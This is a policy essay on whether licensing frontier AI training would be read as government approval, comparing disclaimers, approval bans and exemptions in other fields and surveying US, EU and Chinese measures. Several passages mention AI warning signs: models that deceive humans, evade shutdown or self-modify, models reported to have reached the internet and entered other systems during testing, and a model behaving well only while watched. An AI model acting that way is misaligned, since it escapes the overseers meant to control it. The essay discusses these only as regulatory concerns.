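A first law can create some of these supporters. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) proposes that governments can use imperfect climate policies to overcome the barriers to stricter ones. For example, subsidies for renewable power create companies that profit from further action against fossil fuels. Licensing frontier AI would create work for safety auditors and security firms, who would have a similar interest in stricter licence conditions. But they would have no such interest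 in a ban, because their customers would be the licensed developers.

A first law is also more likely to lead to stricter rules if it includes a way to tighten them automatically. Switzerland's carbon tax rose on a set schedule whenever emissions fell too slowly, and the French and Canadian taxes also had planned increases. Governments that write such schedules probably want strict rules already, which would explain part of the schedules' success. The schedules don't always last, either. France halted its increases after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018, and Ireland abandoned some of its planned increases. An AI licensing law could lower its computing threshold every year unless the legislature voted otherwise. Opponents would then have to win a vote to stop the rules from tightening, and the rules would tighten even if legislators had tired of the issue.

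Rules are easier to tighten when licences expire and the holder has no right to a new one. The Detroit reactor closed when its licence ran out, while Germany had to compensate companies that had invested on the promise of a longer extension. A regulator that does not also promote the industry should be freer to refuse licences, and American nuclear regulation became stricter after Congress separated regulation from promotion. But the Three Mile Island accident followed only five years later, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the separation. Britain's embryo authority asked for a looser limit on research even though it was never set up to promote research.

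Accidents are the hardest of these influences to control. Three Mile Island harmed few people, if any, but it frightened the public and showed the regulator which faults to correct. A licensing authority would be in a good position to tighten its rules after similar accidents with frontier AI. But if the first serious accident were going to be a catastrophe, the rules would have to be strict enough beforehand to prevent it.

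## Can a regulator set limits without conferring approval?

A regulator that has to set strict rules before any accident will often issue licences while it still doubts that the activity is safe. Lawmakers have also had to set limits on vitamins, rockets, civil wars, shares, cigarettes and cannabis without appearing to approve of them. They have required disclaimers, banned companies from claiming official approval, kept prohibitions in place while exempting some people, and chosen less reassuring legal categories.

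### Disclaimers

A company may claim that a dietary supplement, such as a vitamin or fish oil, supports some function of the body without first getting the FDA's approval, provided the label carries a disclaimer. According to the National Law Review, the disclaimer begins "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and adds that the product is not intended to treat or prevent any disease.

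The disclaimer is still compulsory, but the FDA has relaxed its rule on where companies must print it. In a December letter to the industry, deputy commissioner Kyle Diamantas said the agency had "rarely, if ever" enforced the requirement to repeat the disclaimer on every panel of the label that makes such a claim, and would not enforce it while considering a change (FDA, 2025). In May 2026, the Council for Responsible Nutrition, the trade association for supplement makers, was still asking for a permanent rule (*CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement*, 2026). Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, warned that companies could make the disclaimer less noticeable, which the health department denied (HealthDay, *FDA May Reduce How Often Supplement Warnings Appear on Labels*).

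Fewer disclaimers may make little difference, because most people already ignore them. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarises a review of 11 studies that found consumers wrongly believed the government vouched for supplements. According to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, the same review found that the disclaimer did not change how safe people thought a supplement was, and that many dismissed it as legal protection. Telling people that the FDA had approved a product made them think it was safer. People seem to notice official approval much more than a disclaimer.

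Companies have little reason to help consumers notice disclaimers. Hua, Granger and colleagues (2021), in *A content analysis of marketing on the packages of dietary supplements*, found no FDA disclaimers on the front of packages for weight-loss or muscle-building products. Products with disclaimers or warnings also made more claims on average. This is partly because the claims trigger the disclaimer, which also means that companies can treat the disclaimer as a condition of making a claim.

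People also miss legal distinctions in the claims themselves. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed each of 2,239 American adults one of four fish oil labels. Of those whose label made no health claim, 53.9 per cent thought the product was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack. The figure was 62.5 per cent for a label that said "supports heart health", although the law does not treat those words as a claim to prevent disease. It was 60.3 per cent for a label that said fish oil "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" on the front and stated in small print on the back that the research was inconclusive. The small print did not cancel the claim, though it may have weakened it. The experiment can't show by how much, because no group saw the claim without the small print.

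Stronger wording seems to work better. A Federal Trade Commission study concluded that "strong" disclaimers could significantly change how much scientific proof people thought a health claim had, according to The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study*. *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010), an experiment on advertisements for investment funds, found that the standard warning that past performance does not guarantee future results had no effect on people's willingness to invest. A warning that high fund returns generally don't last worked much better.

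Like the standard warning, the sentence "this licence is not a finding of safety" tells readers what the authority has not done and leaves them to work out why that matters. An authority could instead give readers a fact about the danger, such as that nobody can tell before training whether the model will help people make biological weapons. No one has yet tested such a sentence on a licence.

**Spaceflight.** The U.S. Code requires a blunter warning for space tourists. Before taking a customer's money, a company with a launch licence must tell them in writing "that the United States Government has not certified the launch vehicle as safe". To carry the customer, it must also describe the vehicle's safety record and obtain written consent. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) put the notice into effect, and the law was still in force in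 May 2026.

The notice is accurate because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches mainly to protect people on the ground. Until 2028, it may restrict a vehicle's design to protect people on board only if the feature has already seriously hurt or killed someone on a licensed or permitted flight, or come close to doing so. Another section of the U.S. Code still allows the government to "prohibit, suspend, or end immediately" a launch. A state can therefore decline to certify something as safe while keeping the power to stop it.

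We don't know whether the notice makes customers more cautious. They have better reason to read it than someone buying vitamins, since they are about to spend a lot of money and must sign a form. As of May 2025, no customer had died on a commercial flight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, although a crew member died on a test flight in 2014.

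But a space tourist who takes the warning seriously can stay at home. The people endangered by a frontier training run are more like those living under the rocket's path, who haven't consented to the risk. American law requires the FAA to consider those people's safety before it licenses the launch, instead of giving them a disclaimer.

**The laws of war.** Some treaties contain disclaimers addressed to governments. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share an Article 3 that sets minimum standards for the treatment of civilians and prisoners in civil wars. Its last sentence provides that applying these standards "shall not affect the legal status of the Parties to the conflict". A government can therefore treat captured rebels humanely without recognising them. The preamble to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states and some wars of national liberation, states that nothing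 in the Protocol can be construed as "legitimizing or authorizing any act of aggression". All five treaties are in force. Every state has joined the Conventions, but the United States has not ratified the Protocol.

According to the Red Cross's 1952 commentary on the Geneva Conventions, the states negotiating them would never have adopted Article 3 without the sentence in it. The sentence was less successful at reassuring governments afterwards, and those fighting rebels have often denied that there was an armed conflict at all, partly from fear that admitting one would raise the rebels' standing.

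In 1987 President Ronald Reagan refused to seek ratification of Protocol I, saying that the United States must not "give recognition and protection to terrorist groups". The Protocol repeats the disclaimer about legal status, but it also gives some irregular fighters the right to be treated as prisoners of war, and Reagan objected both to that right and to the recognition it implied. A disclaimer is unlikely to convince people who think the rest of the text confers a real advantage. An AI law with a clause disclaiming endorsement of licensed developers would have the same problem if it also protected them from lawsuits. The clause might still help the law pass, because legislators who wanted a ban could vote for licensing without appearing to give up their position.

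### Bans on claiming approval

Companies that sell shares to the American public must usually register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff check whether a company has disclosed what the law requires, not whether the shares are a good investment. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* section, which dates from 1933 and was in force in July 2026, registration does not mean the SEC has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to" a security, and nobody may tell a buyer that it does.

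Congress has extended this rule to the SEC's silence. Under the U.S. Code section on securities trading, no "action or failure to act" by the SEC counts as approval. A similar clause would be useful in an AI law, because a developer could otherwise claim that officials who saw its plans and didn't object had approved them. Another section, on bonds, makes it unlawful to "represent or imply in any manner whatsoever" that the SEC has approved a bond.

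SEC rules also require companies to print a statement on the cover of a prospectus that the SEC has not approved the shares. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, its prospectus will need this statement. There is little evidence on whether small investors notice it, and the experiment on investment funds gives no reason to expect it to have much effect. The ban is useful mainly because it lets officials punish a company that lies. It would not have stopped London Capital & Finance, the British firm that sold unregulated bonds, from truthfully telling savers that it was authorised.

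The American tobacco statute goes further and forbids companies to convey to consumers that the FDA has approved or endorsed a tobacco product, or considers it safe. It also forbids them to convey that a product is "safe or less harmful by virtue of" FDA regulation or inspection, or because it complies with the agency's rules. Congress passed these bans in 2009, and they were still in the U.S. Code in December 2025.

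Tobacco companies challenged the ban on "less harmful" claims as a violation of free speech, and a U.S. District Court in Kentucky struck it down in 2010. The judge thought the ban would cover journalists, doctors and scientists who wanted to tell consumers about the effects of regulation, and doubted that Congress needed it in addition to the other bans.

In *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. USA* (2012), the Sixth Circuit appeal judges reversed that decision. They interpreted the ban as covering only commercial statements by the tobacco industry, and held that such statements were misleading. They reasoned that even if one tobacco product is less harmful than another, the FDA's process is not what makes it so. In April 2013, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States of America* (2012).

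Congress predicted that consumers would be "confused and misled" by claims of FDA approval. The e-cigarette experiment described earlier supports that prediction, but it also shows the limits of the ban. Even accurate wording about authorisation made many participants think the product was safe. Adult smokers responded most to a news story, and the appeal judges interpreted the law as not restricting journalists.

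A similar ban for AI would be easiest to defend if the licence did little to improve safety. American courts let the government forbid misleading advertisements, but they protect truthful ones for lawful products. The government can restrict those only if the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and fits it reasonably closely. If licence conditions made a developer's models harder to steal, the developer could truthfully say that its training was safer because of the licence. The tobacco companies argued similarly that the FDA's product standards exist to make products less harmful. The appeal judges were not persuaded, but the case concerned a product that nobody can use safely. A narrower ban, on claiming that the authority had *found* the training safe, would probably survive a court challenge if the authority had made no such finding.

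### Exemptions from a prohibition

The Netherlands has tried to permit cannabis sales without making them legal. Selling the drug is a crime under the Dutch Opium Act, but since the 1970s prosecutors have had a policy of not charging some sellers. Under national guidelines, a "coffee shop" must not advertise, sell hard drugs, cause a nuisance or admit anyone under 18. It may sell each customer no more than 5 grams a day and keep no more than 500 grams in stock. Mayors decide whether to allow coffee shops in their towns and can close those that break the rules.

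A coffee shop owner therefore has less than an ordinary licence would give. A licence would make the trade lawful, but under this policy it remains a crime, and the owner knows only when to expect no prosecution. The state can truthfully say that it has never legalised the trade.

Coffee shops seem to have influenced Dutch cannabis use more than the law did. In *Interpreting Dutch Cannabis Policy* (1997), Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter found little sign that the formal change in 1976 increased use. But between 1984 and 1996, as coffee shops multiplied and became more visible, the share of Dutch people aged 18 to 20 who had ever used cannabis rose from 15 to 44 per cent. MacCoun and Reuter attributed part of the rise to commercial promotion. Other researchers have disputed their comparisons, and cannabis use also rose in several other countries in the 1990s. Still, nothing suggests that keeping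 cannabis formally illegal held use back.

The policy also left the state unable to control what the shops sold. Officials tolerated sales to customers but not the growers who supplied the shops, so the cannabis came from criminals and no inspector checked it. Ten municipalities are now testing a system in which coffee shops buy from government-licensed growers.

A government that only promised not to prosecute developers for frontier training would have similar trouble. Developers might hesitate to show inspectors evidence of a crime, and the most cautious companies might be the first to leave. But the Dutch policy has one advantage worth copying, which is that a tolerated seller has little basis for claiming a right to continue. A licensing law could achieve this more openly by keeping a general prohibition and granting each developer a short legal exemption.

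### Choosing the category

People may infer less from a permission if it belongs to a category they don't associate with safety. The FDA "approves" medicines but only "authorizes" tobacco products. Nicotine can be sold as either, depending partly on what the maker intends the product for. A company can seek approval for a nicotine product as a treatment for tobacco dependence, and under the U.S. Code an approved treatment does not count as a modified-risk tobacco product, the category for products sold as less harmful.

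Many people miss the distinction, as the interviews about e-cigarettes showed, and those who notice it may draw the wrong conclusion. Filter's *FDA Decries Vape Misinformation of Its Own Making* argues that the FDA's refusal to use the word "approve" helps campaigners to imply that e-cigarettes are as dangerous as cigarettes. Its author, who campaigns for safer alternatives to smoking, cites research in which only 18 per cent of adult smokers knew that e-cigarettes contain fewer harmful chemicals. Many things besides the FDA's wording could explain that figure, but withholding approval from every product does make it harder for people to learn which ones are less dangerous. If an authority described every AI developer as "not approved", customers could not tell from that description which developers were careful.

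American law regulates supplements separately from medicines and with less scrutiny, yet consumers still assume the government has checked them. A separate category can't lower people's expectations if they don't know what it requires. Gambling, the category British MPs preferred for crypto, is familiar to everyone, but frontier training has no equivalent. The closest may be explosives or dangerous germs, and a permit from an agency known for controlling those would probably seem less like an endorsement than one from a ministry of technology. But such an agency would also know less about AI and might review applications badly.

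### Outline of a licence that withholds approval

A legislature could combine these methods in a law on frontier training. In outline, it might provide that:

1. Nobody may train a model above a set threshold of computing power, but the authority may exempt a named developer for one training run.
2. Each exemption lists the serious dangers that the authority could not rule out, including any that nobody yet knows how to test for.
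3. The exemption ends on a fixed date, or earlier if the run exceeds the computing power that the developer declared. The holder has no right to another.
4. The holder may not tell customers, investors or recruits that the authority has endorsed its training or found it safe.
5. The authority must refuse a developer that fails a security audit, cannot show that it is able to halt the run, or cannot explain why an earlier model evaded its controls. It may refuse on other serious safety grounds, and must publish its reasons.

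An exemption from a ban on training would still be a licence, but calling it an exemption would remind people that training is otherwise forbidden. Lawyers and foreign governments would notice the prohibition, though newspaper readers might see only a headline saying the government had cleared a new model. The ban would also be harder to pass than a bill that only set up a licensing office, because legislators would have to vote to outlaw something that some of their country's most valuable companies already do.

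The list of unresolved dangers would help journalists, legislators and safety researchers, but someone harmed by the model could quote it in court. Developers would therefore press for vague wording, and officials who feared an inquiry might agree to it. The authority would have to keep some details secret because they would help attackers. Models below the threshold would have no such list, and people might wrongly find its absence reassuring. The developer's own engineers would probably learn little from the list, except that officials knew about the dangers and let the work proceed.

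Writing down a danger might even make officials more willing to accept it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment in which advisers earned more if the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not. Regulators have different motives, but they too might feel they had done their duty once they had warned everyone.

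An expiry date would send the clearest signal to investors, who would have to plan for the possibility that training stopped. They would therefore demand higher returns, and developers might hurry to finish before the deadline. The public would be unlikely to notice the date. If the authority granted a developer a fifth exemption in a row, that might even reassure people more than the first one did.

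Legislatures also postpone deadlines. When Congress limited the FAA's power to protect people aboard spacecraft, the limit was due to expire at the end of 2012. Congress has since extended it eight times, according to the amendments listed in the U.S. Code, and in 2024 it moved the date from 2025 to 2028. Under the outline above, training would stop if nobody acted, so inaction would favour caution. But a legislature under pressure from a company with idle chips could extend an exemption just as easily.

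The restriction on marketing covers investors and recruits because a ban that protected only consumers, like the tobacco one, would miss the people who fund and build frontier models. Developers could still say truthfully that they hold an exemption, partly because a ban on saying so might be struck down in court and partly because customers may want to know who has passed a security audit. Many people would still infer from the exemption alone that the training was safe. The law also could not stop a minister from praising the company at a press conference.

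Publishing the grounds for refusal would tell developers and foreign governments what the authority considers intolerable. But developers would also prepare for the listed dangers and neglect the rest, so the outline lets the authority refuse on unlisted grounds too. That power makes the rules less predictable for companies and makes each exemption look more like a judgement that nothing else was wrong. People who never read the law would learn about the grounds only if the authority refused someone.

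### If nobody is ever refused

If an authority granted every application, developers would treat the prohibition as paperwork, and the public would see one model after another go ahead. People would then judge whether training was acceptable more by the authority's decisions than by the wording of the law. The spread of Dutch coffee shops probably influenced views of cannabis in the same way.

In 2013, newspapers reported that the US court that approves secret surveillance had refused only 11 of more than 33,900 applications since 1979. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied that the figure left out applications that officials had changed or withdrawn after the court raised concerns. He wrote that about 24 per cent of applications over three months that year had been substantially changed. An AI authority could likewise improve many applications without refusing any, but the public would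 know only if it published the changes and withdrawals along with its decisions.

Few companies train frontier models, so for some years a record with no refusals would also be weak evidence that the authority was lenient. An authority that refused one application in ten on average would have about a 35 per cent chance of granting all of the first ten (0.9 to the power of ten). It would be wrong to call it a rubber stamp on that basis alone, though many people probably would.

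Refusals, however, make the remaining licences more reassuring. Suppose that developers submit 100 applications, of which 10 are for dangerous training runs. If the authority grants them all, 10 per cent of licensed runs are dangerous. If it refuses 8 of the dangerous runs and mistakenly refuses 5 of the 90 safe ones, only 2 of the 87 licensed runs (about 2.3 per cent) are dangerous. People would then be right to trust a licence more. An authority that screened applications carefully could therefore not avoid conferring some approval, but it would also have less reason to avoid it.

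Which applications a regulator refuses matters as well as how many. The FDA has refused most applications for e-cigarettes, but between 2019 and 2022 it issued 421 orders allowing the sale of tobacco products through a separate route for products similar to existing ones, including 127 for ordinary cigarettes, according to Filter. An AI law with a similar shortcut could let a developer train a dangerous model because it resembled one already in use, while the authority pointed to the other applications it had refused.

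Governments also act outside the licensing system. If a government subsidised a developer's data centre, bought its models for the army and invited its chief executive on trade missions, investors and other governments would have good reason to give those decisions more weight than a disclaimer in the licence.

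## What would current AI laws and bills signal?

The United States, the European Union and China do not require developers to hold a licence to train frontier AI, so no authority there has a record of refusing one. But some legislators have proposed requiring a licence, and governments have adopted other measures that people could take as approval or as a warning.

Five questions help compare these measures. What may a developer do by default? What must the authority find before it gives permission? Can it refuse or revoke permission? May the developer advertise the result? Does anything stay forbidden, whatever evidence the developer offers?

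| Measure | Default | Required finding | Power to refuse or revoke | Advertising | What stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | No advanced training during a pause, then only with a charter | Whatever the new department's safety rules require | Both | No limit in the sponsors' summary | Superintelligence, and perhaps systems with certain warning signs |
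| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | Train freely, but disclose information before release | None | Release blocked only if the developer withholds information | No certificate to advertise | No type of model |
| Anthropic's draft US bill | Train and release | Imminent catastrophic threat, before a model can be stopped | Only through a judge | No licence to advertise | Whatever a judge halts |
| EU AI Act | Train and sell, subject to safety duties | None beforehand | Officials can restrict or withdraw a model | Developers may say they signed a code of practice | Certain uses, such as social scoring |
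| China's 2023 rules | Train freely, but register before offering a service to the public | The service passes a security assessment | Both | Apps must display their registration | Services that produce banned content |
| White House accord | Train and release, with promised controls and audits | None | Neither | No legal limit | Nothing |

### A ban, a pause and a charter

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest of any US bill to a training licence. Press reports give different dates for its introduction because its sponsors publicised it twice. On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced "forthcoming" legislation in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and MeriTalk reported this as the introduction in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development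 pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The sponsors also changed their description of what the bill would ban. An early summary by Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release announcing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across *most* domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

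The change affects what a licence could mean, because a company could seek permission for anything the ban doesn't cover. The bill's early wording might have outlawed a model as good as a competent professional at many kinds of work, but the government might license that model under the later wording.

The bill would also pause the development of "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice that much. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt through further training) a covered system, and companies could not deploy systems they had not yet released. Taken literally, this could stop a developer from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

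After the pause, companies would need permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reports differ on whether they would need it before training or only before deployment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mention approval before deployment. Wilkins describes a permit for any work on advanced AI.

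Other accounts suggest that both are right, because the bill has two stages. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Tom's Guide likewise reports that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute models, and then approval for each model before deploying it. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans to the department before starting development.

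The charter would apply to a company, and the reports do not mention a separate permit for each training run. The charter is therefore more likely to create a halo effect than a licence for a single run. A developer could truthfully call itself "federally chartered", as many American banks can, and people might assume that officials had examined everything it was training. London Capital & Finance benefited from a similar assumption about its bonds. The separate approval before release would protect customers better than those bondholders were protected, but it would not protect people endangered by a model still in training.

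### What would a charter assert?

The signal would depend largely on rules that the department had not yet written. If those rules listed fixed security measures, a charter would confirm only that a company had them. But the sponsors want rules and reviews that "ensure safe and secure development and deployment". If the department claimed to meet that standard, it would be telling people that the models it approved were safe.

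The bill's ban on systems that show warning signs could make approval even more reassuring. Roll Call reports that the ban covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding such a system.

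Stan describes self-modification less strictly, as a warning sign that officials would watch for. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the *destruction* of superintelligence but the *removal* of dangerous capabilities. The bill may therefore allow a developer to repair a system that shows a warning sign, as long as nobody uses the system in the meantime.

A strict regulator might approve few models. MeriTalk describes incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the internet during testing and got into other organisations' systems without permission. If officials treated that behaviour as a banned characteristic, they could refuse to approve models from these three leading developers.

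If officials did approve a model, however, they would be implying that it could not deceive people or attack computers on its own. Banning these abilities would therefore give people more reason to trust an approved model. But it might also lead them to trust it more than the tests justified, because nobody can yet test for these abilities reliably. A model capable of deception might behave well only while officials were watching.

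The department would have more ways of checking than most regulators. According to Wilkins, developers would have to give it complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Tom's Guide reports that it could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. If officials used these powers, a charter would be better evidence of safety. The department could also act when it learned that granting a charter had been a mistake.

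### The day the pause ends

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, even if no one had shown that frontier training had become safe. But people could easily take the end of a safety pause to mean that training is now safe.

The same charter could therefore send different signals at different times. When the bill passed, people would compare the charter with today's freedom to train and might worry more about AI. When the department issued the first charters months or years later, people would compare them with the pause and might relax, even though the rules had not changed.

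The president would appoint the head of the department. Leaving posts empty would prolong the pause, so a president who disliked regulation and wanted to help developers would have to fill them quickly with people who would write lenient rules. The charters could then reassure the public without reducing the danger much.

The permanent ban on superintelligence might also make other AI development look moderate. A developer could point out that Congress had outlawed the truly dangerous kind of AI and left the developer's own work legal. But because nobody can predict exactly what abilities training will produce, a chartered developer could build a banned system by accident. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. A developer accused of recklessness might cite its charter and the plans it had shown officials as evidence that it had been careful.

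The penalties would give a clearer warning than the charter. The sponsors compare them to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business. HK01 reports that employees who were not decision-makers could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. An engineer might pay more attention to that ban than to any implication in a charter that the company is respectable.

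### What its sponsors and supporters say

Sanders told reporters it was "irresponsible" to "allow" AI companies to build more advanced products when the people running them admit that control is slipping away, Roll Call reports. He is holding the government responsible for what it allows, so his argument would also apply to the department he wants to create. Every charter would allow a developer to move forward, although with checks that do not exist now.

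Casar has been more positive about what would remain legal. According to Roll Call, he stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. He also complained that companies were making voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry". The comparison supports stricter rules, but it also suggests that a government could regulate advanced AI like other industries. Neither sponsor describes a charter as an endorsement.

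Some people in the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. Scholz thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course and welcomed a ban on superintelligence. They evidently did not need official disapproval to become worried. But the views of a few employees willing to sign a public statement are poor evidence of how their colleagues would react to a charter.

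The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". If Congress later adopted one, campaigners for a ban would have to persuade people that it was only a first step.

### After the November elections

When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Republicans controlled Congress and it had little chance of passing. On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, also an original sponsor, then said the party's top priorities "on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Wilkins reported on 11 November that the bill was gaining support, but that it was unclear whether more moderate Democrats would back it.

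After the election, The Standard reported that both versions were still in committee, the House bill in Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill in Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If neither passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. President Trump could also veto a bill that Congress passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

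Forkast, a news site, judged before the election that the bill worked more as a "legislative marker" than as an immediate threat to AI companies. Even if the bill never passes, it could change what people infer from a milder law. If Congress debates a ban and adopts a licence instead, voters may conclude that legislators examined the case for prohibition and found it weak, when the real reason might be the president's veto. Voters would have less reason to conclude this if Congress adopted a licence without debating a ban.

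An earlier bill by the same senator could turn a licensing law into an official assurance. On 25 March 2026, Sanders (2026) proposed a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passes legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". If the bill became law, anyone who wanted to end the moratorium would have to argue that a later AI law met this condition. Data-centre companies would have a strong reason to describe even weak licensing rules as adequate protection.

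### Inspection without permission

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced AI systems before deploying them. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that this information would include each system's weights, architecture and training data. The department would evaluate the systems and advise Congress, but would not have to find a system safe before its developer released it.

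The bill's disclosure rule would apply at deployment, which the text published by congress.wiki defines as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore train a model and use it internally without triggering the rule.

A developer whose model had been through the programme could still advertise that federal experts had examined it, without mentioning that they had no power to reject it on safety grounds. The Department of Energy also maintains America's nuclear weapons, which might make people associate AI with danger, but could equally make the examination sound more thorough. A clause stating that an agency's silence does not count as approval, like the one in securities law, would give officials a way to correct such claims.

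The bill would also require a plan for permanent federal oversight, so its text would present the arrangement as unfinished. The post on MIRI's website praises the bill as "very forward-looking" because it would help the government understand AI before deciding what to do. MIRI wants a ban on frontier development, so its support for this bill suggests people can accept a limited law without thinking it makes training acceptable.

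Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a judge could stop a model, and only for an imminent catastrophic threat. The bill would give companies no licence to advertise. But if officials asked a judge to stop a model and lost, the developer would have a court ruling in its favour. Many people would probably think the judge had cleared the model, when the judge had decided only that the government had not proved an imminent catastrophic threat.

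That could be more reassuring than a licence, because courts are expected to be independent of both sides. But it would be a poor guide to long-term risk. A model likely to help criminals build weapons over several years might not pose an imminent threat, so officials might never bring a case against it. The public would then have to decide whether the lack of a case meant that the model was safe or only that the legal test was hard to meet.

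### Europe's risk label

The EU AI Act does not require approval for frontier training either, but it gives the most powerful models an alarming label, "systemic risk". It presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The same amount of computing power that puts a model on this list would make its developer seek a charter under the Sanders and Casar bill.

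Developers of listed models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect in August 2026, and Forkast reports that the Commission has requested information from more than 30 AI companies. These requests are not accusations, and answering one does not give a company permission to continue. But if the Commission examines a listed model and takes no action, the developer may say that the model complies with European law. People could take that as a finding that the model is safe, although models do not need the Commission's approval before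 they go on sale.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice also gives companies a less formal badge. In 2025, the Commission told developers that signing the code would reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Meta refused. A signatory can advertise its commitment, but signing doesn't show whether the company has kept it.

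The Act also bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases. These bans signal to the public that European governments reject particular uses. They do not mark any level of model capability as unacceptable, so a developer could train an extremely dangerous model without breaking them.

### Registration in China

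Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. Regulators can refuse to register a service, so registration works much like a licence to release it. The rules exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so training a frontier model does not itself require this permission.

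The rules also require services to respect "core socialist values" and avoid content such as calls to overthrow the state. A registration is therefore better evidence of what a chatbot is likely to tell its users than of whether its developer could lose control of it. A foreign government would be overinterpreting the registration if it took it as evidence that China is cautious about catastrophic AI risk.

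In 2024, China's internet regulator told companies to display the name and registration number of the model behind each public service. The American tobacco law, by contrast, restricts what companies may imply about official approval. The number helps users identify unregistered services, but it also shows them a sign of official permission whenever they check an app's details.

When the same regulator published its first list of registered blockchain services in 2019, it warned that registration did not mean it recognised the companies or their products, and that nobody could use the registration for commercial purposes. Its later approach to AI shows that a government may want people to notice a registration even after warning them not to rely on one.

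### Approval through an auditor

Several American proposals would rely on outside auditors instead of having officials approve models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from the House of Representatives, would license the auditors of frontier developers. Developers would not need a licence, but they could advertise a favourable report from a licensed auditor.

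California legislators have considered similar ideas. The version of SB 813 introduced in 2025 let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times.

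The early version of SB 813 could have endorsed a model more strongly than many licences do. A court would have had to take a private certificate seriously even when someone claimed that the certified model had injured them. AB 1405 would not protect developers in that way, but a company could still describe its auditor as state-registered, and customers might not realise that the state had not examined the model.

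Credit ratings show how official recognition of private evaluators can mislead people. From 1975, American financial regulators gave special status to the ratings of recognised agencies, and many investors relied on those ratings when buying mortgage securities. Many highly rated securities failed in the crisis that began in 2007. The securities' issuers had usually paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules.

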